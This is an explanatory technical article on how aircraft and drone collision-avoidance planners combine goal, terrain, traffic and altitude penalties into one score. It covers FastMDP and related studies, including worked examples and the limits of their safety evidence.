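# How aircraft collision-avoidance policies combine terrain, traffic and near-miss penalties into one score, and how that score is checked for safety

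## Near misses, terrain and the value of a decision: the background

An aircraft collision-avoidance system detects nearby aircraft, estimates whether a collision is close, and issues an instruction to the pilot or autopilot. In many such systems, engineers give each outcome a number, positive for reaching the destination and negative for a collision, a near miss, hitting the ground or flying too low, and the software picks the action with the highest expected total. This one calculation settles every conflict between these aims, but a large enough gain on one item can offset harm on another, so the aircraft's safety depends heavily on how the engineers define the total.

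### The last layer

*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes three layers of protection against mid-air collisions. The first is airspace design and flight planning, which, for example, puts eastbound aircraft at odd altitudes and westbound aircraft at even ones. Air traffic controllers provide the second by instructing aircraft to stay apart, or pilots keep apart by eye where no controller is on duty. The last is collision avoidance, which is most active in the final minute before an impact. *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)*, an entry in the aviation-safety encyclopaedia SKYbrary, calls it a "last-resort safety net irrespective of any separation standards". Airliners use TCAS for this, and ACAS X is its successor.

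The layers together work very well for passenger jets. Katz and colleagues put the current rate at about one mid-air collision in 650 million flight hours. They give a rate of one in 4 million for general aviation in the United States, which is mostly small private aircraft.

Small drones have only seconds to decide how to avoid an aircraft that doesn't broadcast its position. *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (Callari, Kamon and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Amazon's drone-delivery division, reports that a drone can reliably detect and track such aircraft only at ranges under a kilometre.

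### What counts as a near miss

The ownship is the aircraft whose decisions are being considered, and an intruder is any other aircraft it must avoid. A near mid-air collision (NMAC) occurs when an intruder is less than 500 ft from the ownship horizontally and less than 100 ft from it vertically at the same moment. This means the intruder is inside a cylinder centered on the ownship, 1,000 ft across and 200 ft tall.

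Loss of separation is a breach of a wider distance than a near miss, so it gives an earlier warning. In air traffic control, two aircraft count as separated as long as they keep either the horizontal or the vertical minimum distance, so a loss normally requires a breach of both (*Loss of Separation*, an encyclopaedia entry).

A terrain strike is contact with the ground or with a fixed obstacle such as a building. A hard deck is a minimum altitude, set above the ground, below which the designer penalises or forbids flight. Both matter more as aircraft fly lower. *A Fast Markov Decision Process-Based Algorithm for Collision Avoidance* (Bertram, Wei and Zambreno, 2022) lists terrain and buildings among the hazards that air taxis will have to avoid, along with other traffic.

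The NMAC distances have a less scientific origin than their wide use suggests. *Remote ID for separation provision and multi-agent navigation* (2023) traces them to a 1969 study group at the US Federal Aviation Administration, which relied on the distances pilots reported for about 4,500 near misses. *A Quantitatively Derived NMAC Analog for Smaller Unmanned Aircraft Systems* (Weinert, Alvarez and colleagues, 2020) reports that this group used a single distance of 500 ft, and that the cylinder first appeared in a 1983 safety study of TCAS, whose designers were mainly considering the size of the aircraft. Weinert and colleagues found no technical justification for the cylinder's five-to-one shape. Incident-reporting rules still use the single 500 ft distance, and some researchers use other figures. One air-taxi study counted any approach within 100 m as a near miss.

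Engineers count NMACs because collisions are too rare to measure and harder to simulate. A simulation has to include the shapes of two aircraft to establish whether they touched, whereas an NMAC depends only on the positions of two points. Even NMACs are rare enough that estimating their probability can take a great many simulations. Katz and colleagues point out that estimating a probability of one in a billion takes billions of simulated encounters.

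People in aviation have long assumed that no more than one in ten NMACs would be a collision. Weinert and colleagues cite a 2010 analysis, based on wireframe models of aircraft, that found an even lower share, and Katz and colleagues also give it as below 0.1. An NMAC count is therefore a conservative proxy for collisions, at least between crewed aircraft. It is more reliable for comparing two systems if the share is roughly the same for both. A system that turned many wide NMACs into a few very close ones would lower the count but might not reduce the danger.

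For two small drones the cylinder is far too big. Weinert and colleagues calculated that, in a fleet weighted towards small wingspans, about one in ten near misses would be a collision if the cylinder's limits were 50 ft horizontally and 15 ft vertically.

### A decision as a Markov decision process

A Markov decision process (MDP) models repeated decisions using states, actions, transition probabilities and rewards. It assumes that the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. *Policy Validation*, a chapter of the 2022 textbook *Algorithms for Decision Making* by Kochenderfer, Wheeler and Wray, uses an aircraft example small enough to follow by hand. A companion web page, *Aircraft Collision Avoidance*, gives the example's rules.

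An intruder approaches the ownship head-on at a constant closing speed. The state consists of the ownship's altitude relative to the intruder, its vertical rate, the previous advisory, and the seconds until the aircraft meet. The actions are to issue no advisory, command a climb at 5 m/s, or command a descent at 5 m/s.

Each transition covers one second. The altitude changes by the current vertical rate. The vertical rate then moves towards the commanded rate by at most 1 m/s, and a random disturbance adds −2, 0 or +2 m/s with probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25. The reward consists of a penalty of 1 for a collision, which occurs if the aircraft are within 50 m of each other when they meet, and a penalty of 0.01 each time the advisory changes.

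A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. Its value function gives the total reward that the ownship can expect from each state onwards if it follows that policy. Most formulations discount future rewards by multiplying a reward t steps ahead by γᵗ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. Lowering γ can greatly reduce the weight of distant hazards, even if the penalties themselves stay the same. For example, a penalty of 1 that is thirty steps ahead counts as 0.74 now if γ is 0.99, but only 0.04 if γ is 0.9.

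The best achievable value of a state, V(s), satisfies the Bellman equation, which Bertram and colleagues give in this form:

V(s) = maxₐ Σₛ′ T(s, a, s′) [ R(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) ]

Here T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′, and R is the reward for that transition. The value of a state is the immediate reward from the best action plus the discounted value of the next state, averaged over the possible next states. The best policy takes the action that maximizes this average.

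In the textbook example, the time to the meeting falls by one at every step, so a computer can start at the meeting and work backwards. In one state two seconds before the meeting, the ownship is level, 49.5 m above the intruder, with no advisory so far. If none is issued, the aircraft will meet with 47.5, 49.5 or 51.5 m between them, depending on the disturbance. The chance of ending inside 50 m is 0.75, so the value of issuing no advisory, ignoring discounting here and below, is −0.75. A climb advisory adds one metre to each separation, so only the downward disturbance ends in a collision. Its value is −0.26, made up of −0.25 for that risk and −0.01 for the change of advisory. The value of a descent advisory is −0.76, so the best policy commands a climb.

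If the ownship is instead at exactly the intruder's altitude, again with two seconds left, every action ends in a collision. Issuing no advisory has a value of −1 and either manoeuvre has a value of −1.01, so the optimal policy issues no advisory. Katz and colleagues show the same effect in a similar three-action example. It appears as a notch in the policy map close to the intruder, where neither a climb nor a descent can prevent the collision. A pilot might well want the advisory anyway, if only because the model could be wrong about what the aircraft can do.

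### One score from many penalties

Working systems add more terms. The reward function of ACAS X, for example, has a large cost for collision states and smaller ones for issuing, strengthening or reversing an advisory. A planner that also has to fly somewhere needs a reward for arriving, and one that flies low may need terms for terrain strikes and for the hard deck. The general form of such a composite objective is the expected value of the goal reward minus the weighted penalties:

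J = E[ Σₜ γᵗ ( g(sₜ) − Σᵢ wᵢ cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ) ]

Here g is the goal reward, cᵢ measures one unwanted event at step t, and wᵢ is the penalty weight for that event. The measure cᵢ may be 1 if the event happens and 0 otherwise, or it may rise gradually as a hazard gets closer. Designers of real systems vary this formula, and four of their choices most affect how the aircraft behaves.

The weights in the score determine how much of one penalty is worth accepting to reduce another. In the textbook example, one collision carries the same penalty as 100 changes of advisory. Ignoring discounting, an extra change is therefore worthwhile only if it cuts the probability of a collision by more than one percentage point. The figure of 100 does not come from measurement. A designer can instead vary the weights, plot collisions against advisory changes, as *Policy Validation* does, and choose a point on the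 resulting curve.

When there are several hazards at once, the formula adds their penalties. Suppose a left turn brings a penalty of 6 from an intruder and 5 from a hillside, while a right turn brings a penalty of 8. The totals are 11 for left and 8 for right, so the formula favours the right turn. If a designer counted only the worst hazard in each direction, the left turn would be better, at 6 against 8. ACAS X takes roughly this second approach with multiple intruders. It finds the worst value of each action over all the intruders, then selects the action whose worst value is best.

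A similar problem arises when a designer scores a path by adding up penalties over time. The total includes a penalty for every second the aircraft spends near a hazard, so ten seconds at a moderate distance can add up to a larger penalty than one second at a dangerous distance. Scoring the path by its worst moment avoids this, but leaves out how long the exposure lasted.

The remaining choice is which requirements belong in the sum at all.

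### Penalties and limits

A penalty worsens an outcome's total score, but the policy will still accept that outcome when the alternatives score worse. Setting a limit instead removes the outcome from the options before the policy compares totals.

Suppose the penalty is 10 for dipping below the hard deck and 1,000 for an NMAC. The policy will go below the deck whenever doing so cuts the probability of an NMAC by more than one percentage point. The designer may have intended this if the deck is a noise rule with plenty of clear air beneath it, but probably not if the deck sits just above the rooftops. If the deck is a limit instead of a penalty, the aircraft stays above it however high the risk from traffic becomes, which leaves less room to avoid other aircraft. A limit can also conflict with other limits until no permitted action remains, and the designer then needs another rule to choose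 an action.

Some recent drone research treats the ground and the traffic differently for this reason. *Flying over The Uncertain Nature (FORTUNE)* (2026), which plans routes for drones at low altitude, imposes a strict constraint against hitting buildings and other obstacles. It uses a softer constraint for mid-air collisions. The planner models their risk as a probability that rises with the density of drones, and limits that probability instead of capping the number of aircraft.

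Callari and colleagues separate the two more sharply. They draw a tube around the planned route, at most a few tens of metres across, and require the drone never to leave it. The tube's width already allows for ground obstacles, the legal ceiling and the routes of other drones. Inside the tube, the software decides only which direction to dodge, and that decision includes no term for terrain. The paper compares two rules for choosing the direction. One steers directly away from the point where the intruder should pass. The other steers away from the whole plane in which the intruder is likely to be, because the drone's estimate of the intruder's distance is poor. In simulated encounters with crewed aircraft, the second rule had a substantially lower risk ratio, which is the number of unsafe encounters with the system divided by the number without it.

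### Three questions about safety

Someone who calls such a policy safe may be making any of three claims.

The textbook objective simplifies what people want. It gives a miss of 49 m the same penalty as a direct hit, and a miss of 51 m no penalty. It also produces a policy that issues no advisory when a collision is certain. More computing power cannot correct these faults, because the computer is solving the problem as stated. People have to judge the policy's behaviour, so *Policy Validation* recommends simulating a policy before deployment to see whether it does what its designers wanted.

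A separate claim is that the policy optimises its objective. For a small MDP, a computer can find a policy very close to optimal, subject to the coarseness of the grid on which it stores the states. Other methods offer less assurance. The chapter includes a simple hand-written rule that issues an advisory whenever the aircraft are within 50 m vertically and 30 seconds of meeting, regardless of the ownship's vertical rate. It produces advisories about as often as the optimal policy but leads to far more collisions.

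Finally, the claim may be that the resulting flights are safe enough, which can be false even when the policy is exactly optimal. In 10,000 simulated flights, the chapter's optimal policy had three collisions. The 95% confidence interval for the collision probability runs from just below zero to about 6.4 in 10,000, so the true figure is still very uncertain even after that many flights. Safety also depends on the aircraft. The policy was optimised for one whose vertical rate could change by 1 m/s each second. When tested on an aircraft that could manage only a quarter of that, the policy performed poorly in some states because the aircraft took too long to reach the commanded climb or descent.

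## FastMDP: goal, intruders, terrain and minimum altitude in one formula

FastMDP is a planner for air taxis and drones. Several times a second, it scores each position the aircraft could reach next and takes the action that leads to the highest-scoring one. The score rises towards the destination and falls near other aircraft or terrain and at low altitude. Josh Bertram and Peng Wei developed the planner with colleagues at Iowa State University, and the main studies appeared between 2018 and 2023. All the results come from simulation.

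### Peaks instead of tables

The usual way to solve an MDP is value iteration, which applies the Bellman equation to every state repeatedly until the values settle. The work grows with the number of states, and a three-dimensional airspace has an enormous number of them. ACAS X does this work in advance and stores the results in logic tables, which Bertram and colleagues put at 200 MB to 1 GB, depending on the variant. FastMDP needs no table because it uses a regular pattern in the solution to calculate the value of one state without calculating the others.

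Bertram, Yang and Wei (2018), in *Fast Online Exact Solutions for Deterministic MDPs with Sparse Rewards*, proved the pattern for a deterministic MDP with a single positive reward. In a deterministic MDP every action has exactly its intended effect. Their formula is:

V(s) = γ^δ × r / (1 − γ^φ)

Here r is the reward, δ is the smallest number of actions the agent needs to get from state s to the reward, and φ is the smallest number it needs to leave the reward and return. The formula has a fraction because the agent in this version never stops, so it can collect the same reward repeatedly. On a grid, φ is 2 because the agent can step away and back. With γ at 0.9, a reward of 1 is then worth 5.26 in its own cell and 3.84 three cells away. The values form a peak at the reward and fall by 10% with each step away from it.

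In 2022, Bertram and colleagues proved a simpler formula for flights that end on arrival, as an air taxi's does: V(s) = γ^δ × r, where δ is the number of steps to the goal. The proof starts at the goal, where the value is r. One step away, the best action collects r on the next step, so the value is γr, and each further step multiplies it by γ again. If there are several possible destinations, each has its own peak, and the value of a state is the largest value that any of the peaks has there. Adding the peaks would be wrong because the flight ends at the first destination reached, so the aircraft collects only one reward.

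These theorems cover positive rewards only. The planner's treatment of hazards needs a separate justification.

### Risk wells

In the exact solution, a penalty does not spread to neighboring cells the way a reward does. Suppose one cell of a grid carries a penalty of 1,000 and the others carry none. An aircraft in the next cell can avoid the penalty by going elsewhere, so the value of its cell is zero. An aircraft following this solution would therefore have no reason to turn until the last step before the hazard, which is too late for a real aircraft because it cannot change direction instantly.

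The 2022 paper cites a doctoral thesis, Bertram (2020), *A new solution for Markov Decision Processes and its aerospace applications*, for both this result and the remedy, called a risk well. A risk well is a penalty that is largest at the hazard's centre, decays with distance and stops at a set radius. A designer could produce this shape exactly by surrounding the hazard with many chosen penalties, but the calculation is slow. FastMDP instead computes the penalty directly as −r × γ^d inside the radius and zero outside it, where d is the distance to the centre.

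To combine several penalties, the planner reverses their signs, treats them as goals, takes the highest value at each point and reverses the sign again, so only the largest penalty at each point counts. For goals, this rule follows from the theorem because a flight can end at only one of them. That argument fails for hazards because an aircraft can be close to a hillside and an intruder at the same time. Bertram and colleagues acknowledge that their solution is an approximation whenever penalties are present, and leave the proofs for future work.

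Even the goal term only approximates the one in the theorem, because the program measures straight-line distance instead of counting actions. A destination 100 m behind a fixed-wing aircraft is close in a straight line, but the aircraft must make a full turn to reach it. The planner also allows a different discount factor γ for each peak and well, while the theorem uses a single one. In the planner, γ only sets how steeply one term falls with distance, so the total is better understood as a designed score than as the exact value function of a known MDP.

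### How the planner chooses an action

*An Efficient Algorithm for Multiple-Pursuer-Multiple-Evader Pursuit/Evasion Game* (Bertram and Wei, 2019) describes the full planning cycle for simulated dogfights between two teams. The planner first places peaks and wells around the other aircraft, using their current positions and velocities. For each allowed combination of thrust, roll rate and change in angle of attack, it then uses a model of the aircraft to calculate where the aircraft would be in one second, a step called forward projection. The planner scores every projected position, applies the best action for a tenth of a second, and repeats the cycle with updated information.

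The score does not need to account for the aircraft's physical limits, because forward projection produces only candidate positions that the aircraft can reach. A position that would require too tight a turn, for example, is never scored. To plan for a different type of aircraft, a designer only has to replace the aircraft model.

The placement of the wells also depends on a guess about where other aircraft are going. In the dogfights, the planner put wells where an opponent would be after 1, 5 and 10 seconds if it held its course. Each well's radius was the distance the opponent would cover in that time, so every well lay ahead of the opponent and reached back only to its present position. Since the opponent also carried a positive reward of 200 for pursuit, the score favoured an approach from behind, though no rule in the program describes that manoeuvre.

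On a laptop, one decision took 2.3 ms on average with one aircraft per team and 27.6 ms with a hundred per team. The team with the more agile aircraft won every contest, as expected if the planner works. These contests provide little evidence about collision avoidance in civil traffic, where aircraft don't pursue each other.

### The combined formula

The same planner can also schedule flights before departure. In Bertram, Zambreno and Wei (2021), *Scalable FastMDP for Pre-departure Airspace Reservation and Strategic De-conflict*, which first circulated in August 2020, a computer receives requests for flights and finds each one a route free of conflicts with the flights it has already accepted. The score for this task brings all the terms together:

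V = G − max(B, T, I) − A

G is the value of the goal. B, T and I are the penalties for other aircraft in the same planning batch, for terrain and for intruders. A is the altitude penalty, which is outside the maximum, so it is added to the largest of the other penalties.

| Term | Size | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|
| Goal, G | 200 × 0.999^d | Everywhere |
| Terrain, T | 1000 × 0.99^d | Around each terrain centre |
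| Intruder, I | 1000 × 0.97^d | Within 300 + 10t of five points along the intruder's track |
| Altitude, A | 1000 − altitude | Below a threshold altitude |

In the intruder's row, t is how far ahead in time each point lies. The radius grows with t to allow for uncertainty about where the intruder will be. This slightly wider cut-off has almost no effect, because the penalty has already fallen from 1,000 to about 0.1 at 300 units from the centre. The decay factor of 0.97 determines how large the well is in practice.

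The unit of distance matters because the decay applies once per unit. The dogfight model and the 2022 study both use metres, so the distances here are probably in metres too. Bertram and colleagues report that they needed a γ close to 1 because they worked in metres, and suggest that 0.8 or 0.9 might suit kilometres. A factor of 0.999 per metre equals about 0.37 per kilometre. Applying the table's constants to distances in feet would shrink every well to less than a third of its size.

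### A worked example

Suppose an action would take the ownship to a point 1,000 m from its goal, 200 m from the centre of a terrain well and 100 m from the nearest point on an intruder's track. The ownship is above the altitude threshold, and no other aircraft in the batch is near. The goal contributes 73.5, the terrain penalty is 134.0 and the intruder penalty is 47.6. The planner subtracts only the larger penalty, so V is 73.5 − 134.0, or about −60.4. Subtracting both penalties would give about −108.0.

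The first figure, V = −60.4, would be the same without the intruder. As the intruder approaches, its penalty rises, but V doesn't change until that penalty exceeds the terrain's, about 66 m from the intruder. The NMAC cylinder extends about 152 m from the ownship, so an intruder at the same height could be more than 80 m inside it before it affected the score. If the distances were in feet, the intruder would have to come even closer, to about 66 ft.

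The crossover is always at about a third of the distance to the terrain centre, because the two penalties have the same maximum and the intruder's decays about three times as fast. A terrain centre 460 m away can therefore hide an intruder at the edge of the NMAC cylinder, if the terrain well reaches that far. Without terrain, an aircraft flying straight towards both its goal and the intruder would start to lose score about 200 m from the intruder, well outside the NMAC distance, but the hill delays the reaction by more than 130 m.

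The delay can change which action is chosen. Suppose a second action would keep the ownship at the same distance from the goal but put it 5 m further from the terrain and 30 m closer to the intruder.

| Action | Terrain distance | Intruder distance | V, largest penalty only | V, sum of penalties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 200 m | 100 m | −60.4 | −108.0 |
| Second | 205 m | 70 m | −53.9 | −172.5 |

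The second action scores better under the planner's formula because it slightly reduces the terrain penalty and the intruder doesn't affect the score. If the penalties were added together instead, the first action would score much better.

The wells along the intruder's track reduce this problem. If an intruder is flying towards the ownship at 50 m/s, a well four seconds ahead lies 200 m in front of it, and the ownship reacts to that well first. The masking is more serious when the intruder flies alongside, because none of its wells is then much closer to the ownship than the intruder itself.

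A plain sum would also be flawed, because it would count a single intruder up to five times, once for each well on its track, and in dense traffic the total could outweigh everything else. Taking the largest value is a sensible way to combine several guesses about one aircraft, but it makes less sense for separate hazards. A designer could instead take the largest value for each hazard and then add the results.

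The altitude penalty is 1,000 minus the altitude, so it jumps as soon as the aircraft drops below the threshold, and the size of the jump depends on where the threshold is. With a threshold of 500, the penalty just below it is about 500, which is worth incurring only to escape an intruder less than about 23 m away. With a threshold of 900, the penalty starts at about 100, and an intruder 75 m away is enough to justify it. A designer who raised the minimum altitude for extra safety would therefore make crossing it easier to justify.

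### Consequences of the published pseudocode

The FastMDP papers include pseudocode, a simplified listing of the program's steps. Bertram and Wei say they wrote it for clarity and that the working program contains optimisations that are harder to follow. The points below therefore describe the pseudocode and may not apply to the code that produced the results, but they still matter to anyone who builds a planner from the papers.

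The flight-planning study has separate listings for an ordinary processor (CPU) and a graphics processor (GPU). In the CPU listing, the altitude penalty depends on where the aircraft is now, not on where each action would take it. The planner therefore subtracts the same amount from every action's score, so the penalty cannot affect the choice or prompt an aircraft below the threshold to climb. A nearby terrain well can still push the aircraft away from the ground.

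The 2019 dogfight listing avoids this by using the altitude at each projected position, but its penalty can have the wrong sign. Bertram and Wei set the hard deck 500 above the highest terrain and start the penalty 1,000 above the deck, so the threshold is at least 1,500 if the highest terrain is not below zero altitude. The listing subtracts 1,000 minus the altitude from the score. At an altitude of 1,400, this adds 400, twice the maximum reward for pursuing an opponent. The text of the paper uses 10,000 instead of 1,000, which gives a penalty of 8,600 at the same altitude and matches the stated aim of a penalty strong enough to override any reward. The flight-planning formula would have the same fault with any threshold above 1,000.

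The GPU listing scores a whole path by the highest V along it. Suppose one path passes 20 m from an intruder, where V is about −470, and then reaches clear air, where V is 80. Another path stays in clear air throughout, with V steady at 79. The first path scores 80 and the second 79, so the planner chooses the first. If it instead averaged V over ten moments, one of them during the close pass, the first path would score about 25 and the planner would choose the second.

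The same listing starts each path's score at zero and only ever raises it, so all paths whose V is negative at every moment tie at zero. In the worked example, an action at −60 would tie with one at −470. With the goal 1,000 m away, V is negative anywhere within about 260 m of a terrain centre or 86 m of an intruder. With the goal 3,000 m away, these distances grow to about 460 m and 150 m, because the goal's reward is smaller. When every available path lies inside such an area, telling bad options from worse ones matters most, but all the scores are zero and the program typically picks the first action in its list.

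The main result of the flight-planning study is that the planner could schedule new flights against 2,000 to 3,000 known flight plans on an ordinary GPU. Bertram and colleagues expect it to handle more on server hardware. A mistake by the planner is less dangerous than one made while avoiding aircraft in flight, because a computer can check a finished plan for conflicts before takeoff.

### Tuning the weights in 2022

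The 2022 study is the most thorough test of the planner's collision avoidance. Its simulated world is two-dimensional, so it has no terrain, hard deck or altitude penalty. It tests only how well the planner balances reaching a goal against avoiding intruders. In this study, an NMAC is any approach within 150 m, and a loss of separation is any approach within 926 m (half a nautical mile).

Bertram and colleagues also changed how the planner predicts intruders' movements. Before each decision, it now simulates a range of random manoeuvres for every intruder, rather than assuming that they hold their course, and places a well at each resulting position. The baseline settings used 5-second steps out to 20 seconds ahead, a penalty weight of 1,000 for each well and a value of 200 for the goal.

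The researchers made 34 tuning runs. In the first 26 they changed one setting at a time, and in the last eight they combined the promising changes. Penalty weights at or below the goal's 200 seemed to help modestly, though the researchers found it hard to tell whether the differences were significant. A weight of 100 let more aircraft reach their destinations but led to more conflicts. The researchers explain that a weaker penalty lets the aircraft take more shortcuts, especially near busy vertiports, the landing sites for air taxis.

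The arithmetic supports that explanation. At the vertiport, the goal contributes its full 200. If another aircraft is in the same place, a penalty weight of 100 leaves V at +100, so the planner scores being there higher than being far away in empty sky. A weight of 200 brings V to zero, and a weight of 1,000 brings it to −800. The researchers favoured 200 or 500, accepting fewer arrivals for the sake of safety.

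The 2022 experiment also compared three ways of scoring an action from the positions along its projected path: the mean, the sum and the maximum. The mean and the sum performed similarly, and the maximum was clearly worse. The GPU listing uses the maximum for this step, so the result is a practical reason to avoid that rule. The experiment did not test whether a planner should add up the penalties from different hazards or take the largest one, because all the 2022 settings took the largest.

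Projecting the ownship 30 or 45 seconds ahead worked better than 60, although the researchers had expected longer projections to help. This may be partly because of averaging, since a brief close pass counts for less over a longer path. Performance also improved unexpectedly when they removed a filter that kept only about half of each intruder's predicted positions, those nearer its destination. In heavy traffic, aircraft often had to turn away from their destinations to avoid each other, so the filter was discarding positions that mattered. Simulating the intruders in finer time steps reduced NMACs but took much more computing time.

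Each tuning run used a single random seed, the starting number that fixes the simulation's chance events, so small differences between settings could be luck. The researchers then tested two of the tunings over ten seeds, with about 33 simulated hours for each.

### Against ORCA and Monte Carlo tree search

The comparison used two established methods. In Optimal Reciprocal Collision Avoidance (ORCA), each aircraft chooses a velocity that should keep it clear of the others, assuming they all do the same. Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) simulates many possible futures, concentrating on the promising ones. The researchers ran three versions of MCTS. One assumed that intruders hold their course, and another that they act at random. The third had perfect knowledge of the intruders' decisions, which no real aircraft could have, and served as a benchmark.

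MCTS with random intruders had the most NMACs per hour. ORCA and MCTS with straight-flying intruders came next, at similar rates, although ORCA did not complete its run. MCTS with perfect knowledge had the fewest, and both FastMDP tunings had nearly as few. The order for losses of separation was similar, except that ORCA had the most. FastMDP was 4.7 times as fast as ORCA and 5.2 times as fast as MCTS with perfect knowledge. Its one disadvantage was that somewhat fewer aircraft reached their destinations per hour than with MCTS.

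ORCA did worse even though it could change speed as well as heading, while the other methods could only bank. MCTS with random intruders did far worse than FastMDP, although both make much the same assumption about intruders, so the difference must come from something else. One candidate is the objective. MCTS used the simulator's own reward, +1 for arrival and −1 for an NMAC, whereas the penalty from FastMDP's wells increases gradually as the aircraft approaches a hazard. The study therefore compares combinations of objective and search method.

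Every aircraft in a run used the same method, so FastMDP aircraft mostly met others that were also trying to avoid them. The researchers tuned FastMDP in the same simulator they used for the final test. They note that earlier work tuned MCTS in a similar way, which makes the comparison fairer, but the results don't show how either method would perform elsewhere.

With 30 to 40 aircraft in the air at a time, the ten seeds total roughly 12,000 flight hours for each method that completed them. That is enough to rank the methods in traffic that the designers arranged to produce conflicts, but mid-air collisions between airliners are already so rare that it is far too little to show that any method is safe enough for passengers.

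### Buildings in New York

In 2023, Bertram, Zambreno and Wei added obstacles with definite shapes to FastMDP. In *Efficient Unmanned Aerial Systems Navigation with Collision Avoidance in Dense Urban Environments*, they simulated drones flying between skyscrapers in part of New York City. They simplified thousands of building outlines into 330 convex polygons. A route-finder laid out paths along the middle of the streets, and FastMDP guided the drones from one waypoint to the next.

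A round well fits a long building poorly, so the researchers made each polygon a region of constant penalty. They proved that a drone inside one should leave by the shortest path, and that the value of its position is the discounted sum of the penalties it collects on the way out. This is the first proof about negative rewards in the FastMDP papers, but it applies to an MDP with only penalties and no goal.

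The proof extends to several regions as long as they do not touch, and it gives the value at each point as that of the worst region there. It does not settle whether to count only the largest penalty or add them all. A drone inside one region is outside all the others, which contribute nothing, so the largest penalty equals the sum. The two rules differ only where hazards overlap, such as when a drone passes another drone close to a wall.

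This version also moves the altitude penalty inside the maximum, and the listing again calculates it from the drone's current altitude. Together, these mean that if a drone is so low that the altitude penalty exceeds all the others, every action receives the same total penalty. The choice of action then depends only on the goal, not on how close each action would bring the drone to buildings or other drones. As before, this describes the listing, and the code may differ.

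Bertram and colleagues compared FastMDP with ORCA and with two versions of rapidly-exploring random trees (RRT), which grows a branching set of possible paths until one reaches the goal. They released 100 drones, one per second, with random starts and destinations and a top speed of 20 m/s. Each drone knew the exact positions of all the others. FastMDP drones never came closer to each other than 12 or 13 m. ORCA drones passed within 1 or 2 m of each other, and both versions of RRT had many collisions. FastMDP also kept a better distance from buildings than the other methods.

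ORCA was at a disadvantage in this test because it could manoeuvre only in two dimensions and had no information about buildings. RRT is a better comparison because it had information about both buildings and drones and could fly in three dimensions. RRT treats obstacles as forbidden space, so in tight spots nearly every path it tried was blocked, and it often failed to find one that worked. FastMDP could always choose the least bad option, for example by moving closer to a wall to make room for another drone. The researchers argue that penalties may suit this kind of traffic better than strict limits, because no drone controls what the others do.

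This flexibility allows drones to pass closer to each other. The penalty for approaching another drone began at 20 m, but the closest passes were at about 13 m. The researchers had expected drones to come within the penalty distance, so they set it well above the distance at which drones would collide. A 13 m (43 ft) pass is inside even the horizontal NMAC limit that Weinert and colleagues calculated for small drones, but whether it would count as an NMAC depends on how much of the gap was vertical. The drones also had perfect information about each other, and the researchers accept that satellite navigation and current position broadcasts would not be precise or frequent enough for flight this close to buildings. A later version of the planner adds reachable sets and an action shield, which exclude some unsafe actions before the scores are compared.

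## When a penalty fails to act as a limit: two planner experiments

A planner will accept a penalised near miss when every alternative scores worse, so two groups of researchers have tried to make a reward function give more reliable protection. One group, in 2023, added safety mechanisms to a FastMDP-type planner. The other, in 2016, kept a single reward and searched for the collision penalty that would reduce the risk to a required level.

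### Reachable sets as hazards

*Safe and Scalable Real-Time Trajectory Planning Framework for Urban Air Mobility* (Taye, Valenti and colleagues, 2023) replaced FastMDP's guesses about intruders with reachable sets. An aircraft's reachable set contains every position it could occupy within a given time.

The planner estimates this set by simulation. It runs several flights from nearly identical starting states with randomly chosen controls and measures how quickly they spread apart. It then looks for constants K and g such that the distance between two flights after time t is at most K × e^(gt) times their starting distance. Taking logarithms turns this bound into a straight line, so the planner only has to find a line above the sampled points. This is fast enough to do in flight, but a few samples can miss an unusual manoeuvre, so the bound holds only with high probability.

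The score has three terms:

| Term | Size | Decay with distance | Where it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destination | +200 | 0.999 | Everywhere |
| Intruder | −(100t + 500) | 0.97 | Inside the intruder's reachable set |
| Altitude | −(1000 − altitude) | None | Below a penalty altitude |

Here, t appears to be how far ahead each predicted position lies. As in FastMDP, only the largest intruder penalty counts. The published listing again calculates the altitude penalty from the aircraft's current altitude, so the penalty cannot affect the choice of action. The listing has no other term for terrain.

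With these values, progress toward the destination can sometimes offset the penalty for flying dangerously close to an intruder. If distances are in metres, the penalty is only about 5 points at 152 m from the intruder's current position, the edge of the NMAC distance. With the destination 1 km ahead, getting 70 m closer to it also earns about 5 points, and the aircraft covers those 70 m in one second at top speed.

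### Near misses among 32 aircraft

Taye and colleagues tested the planner with 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 aircraft. Each aircraft flew to a vertiport on the opposite side of a region 15 km in radius, so all the routes crossed near the centre. The researchers made the traffic unrealistically difficult because they wanted to represent a failure of the planning that normally keeps flights apart. They ran each setting 25 times with random starting positions and used the standard NMAC distances.

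No version of the planner had an NMAC with eight aircraft or fewer. With more aircraft, the mean number per run was as follows, with standard deviations in brackets:

| Planner | 16 aircraft | 32 aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.36 (5.12) | 9.96 (10.91) |
| With an action shield | 0.68 (2.35) | 2.12 (5.13) |
| With reward shaping | 0.24 (1.20) | 1.48 (3.63) |

With 32 aircraft, both additions helped. The shield reduced the mean by 7.8, more than three times the standard error of that difference. The paper ranks reward shaping above the shield, but the gap between them is 0.64, with a standard error of about 1.3, so it could easily be chance.

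The standard deviations are larger than the means because the NMACs came in clusters. With 16 aircraft and reward shaping, a mean of 0.24 over 25 runs is six NMACs in total, and a standard deviation of 1.20 is possible only if all six happened in the same run. The mean therefore poorly describes what happens when this planner fails.

Zero NMACs in 25 runs is also only limited evidence that NMACs are rare. If each run has a probability p of at least one NMAC, the probability of 25 clean runs is (1 − p)²⁵. This falls below 5% once p is above about 11%, so the 95% upper bound is about 11% per run. The results with eight aircraft are therefore compatible with an NMAC in one run out of nine. Lowering the bound to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 clean runs.

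### A safe action may not exist

Taye and colleagues attribute the plain planner's NMACs to the reward function, which turns a hard constraint into a negative reward that the planner can briefly accept. They also present a theorem that seems to offer a stronger guarantee. Under this theorem, an aircraft that knows the terrain and the states and dynamics of nearby intruders can always choose an action that keeps it out of unsafe areas and lets it reach its goal.

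The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the aircraft enters an unsafe area. It had the locations of the unsafe areas, so it could have chosen an action that avoided them, which contradicts the assumption. But this step assumes that such an action exists, which is what the theorem needs to prove. The hazards may leave no gap to fly through, even when the aircraft has all their locations.

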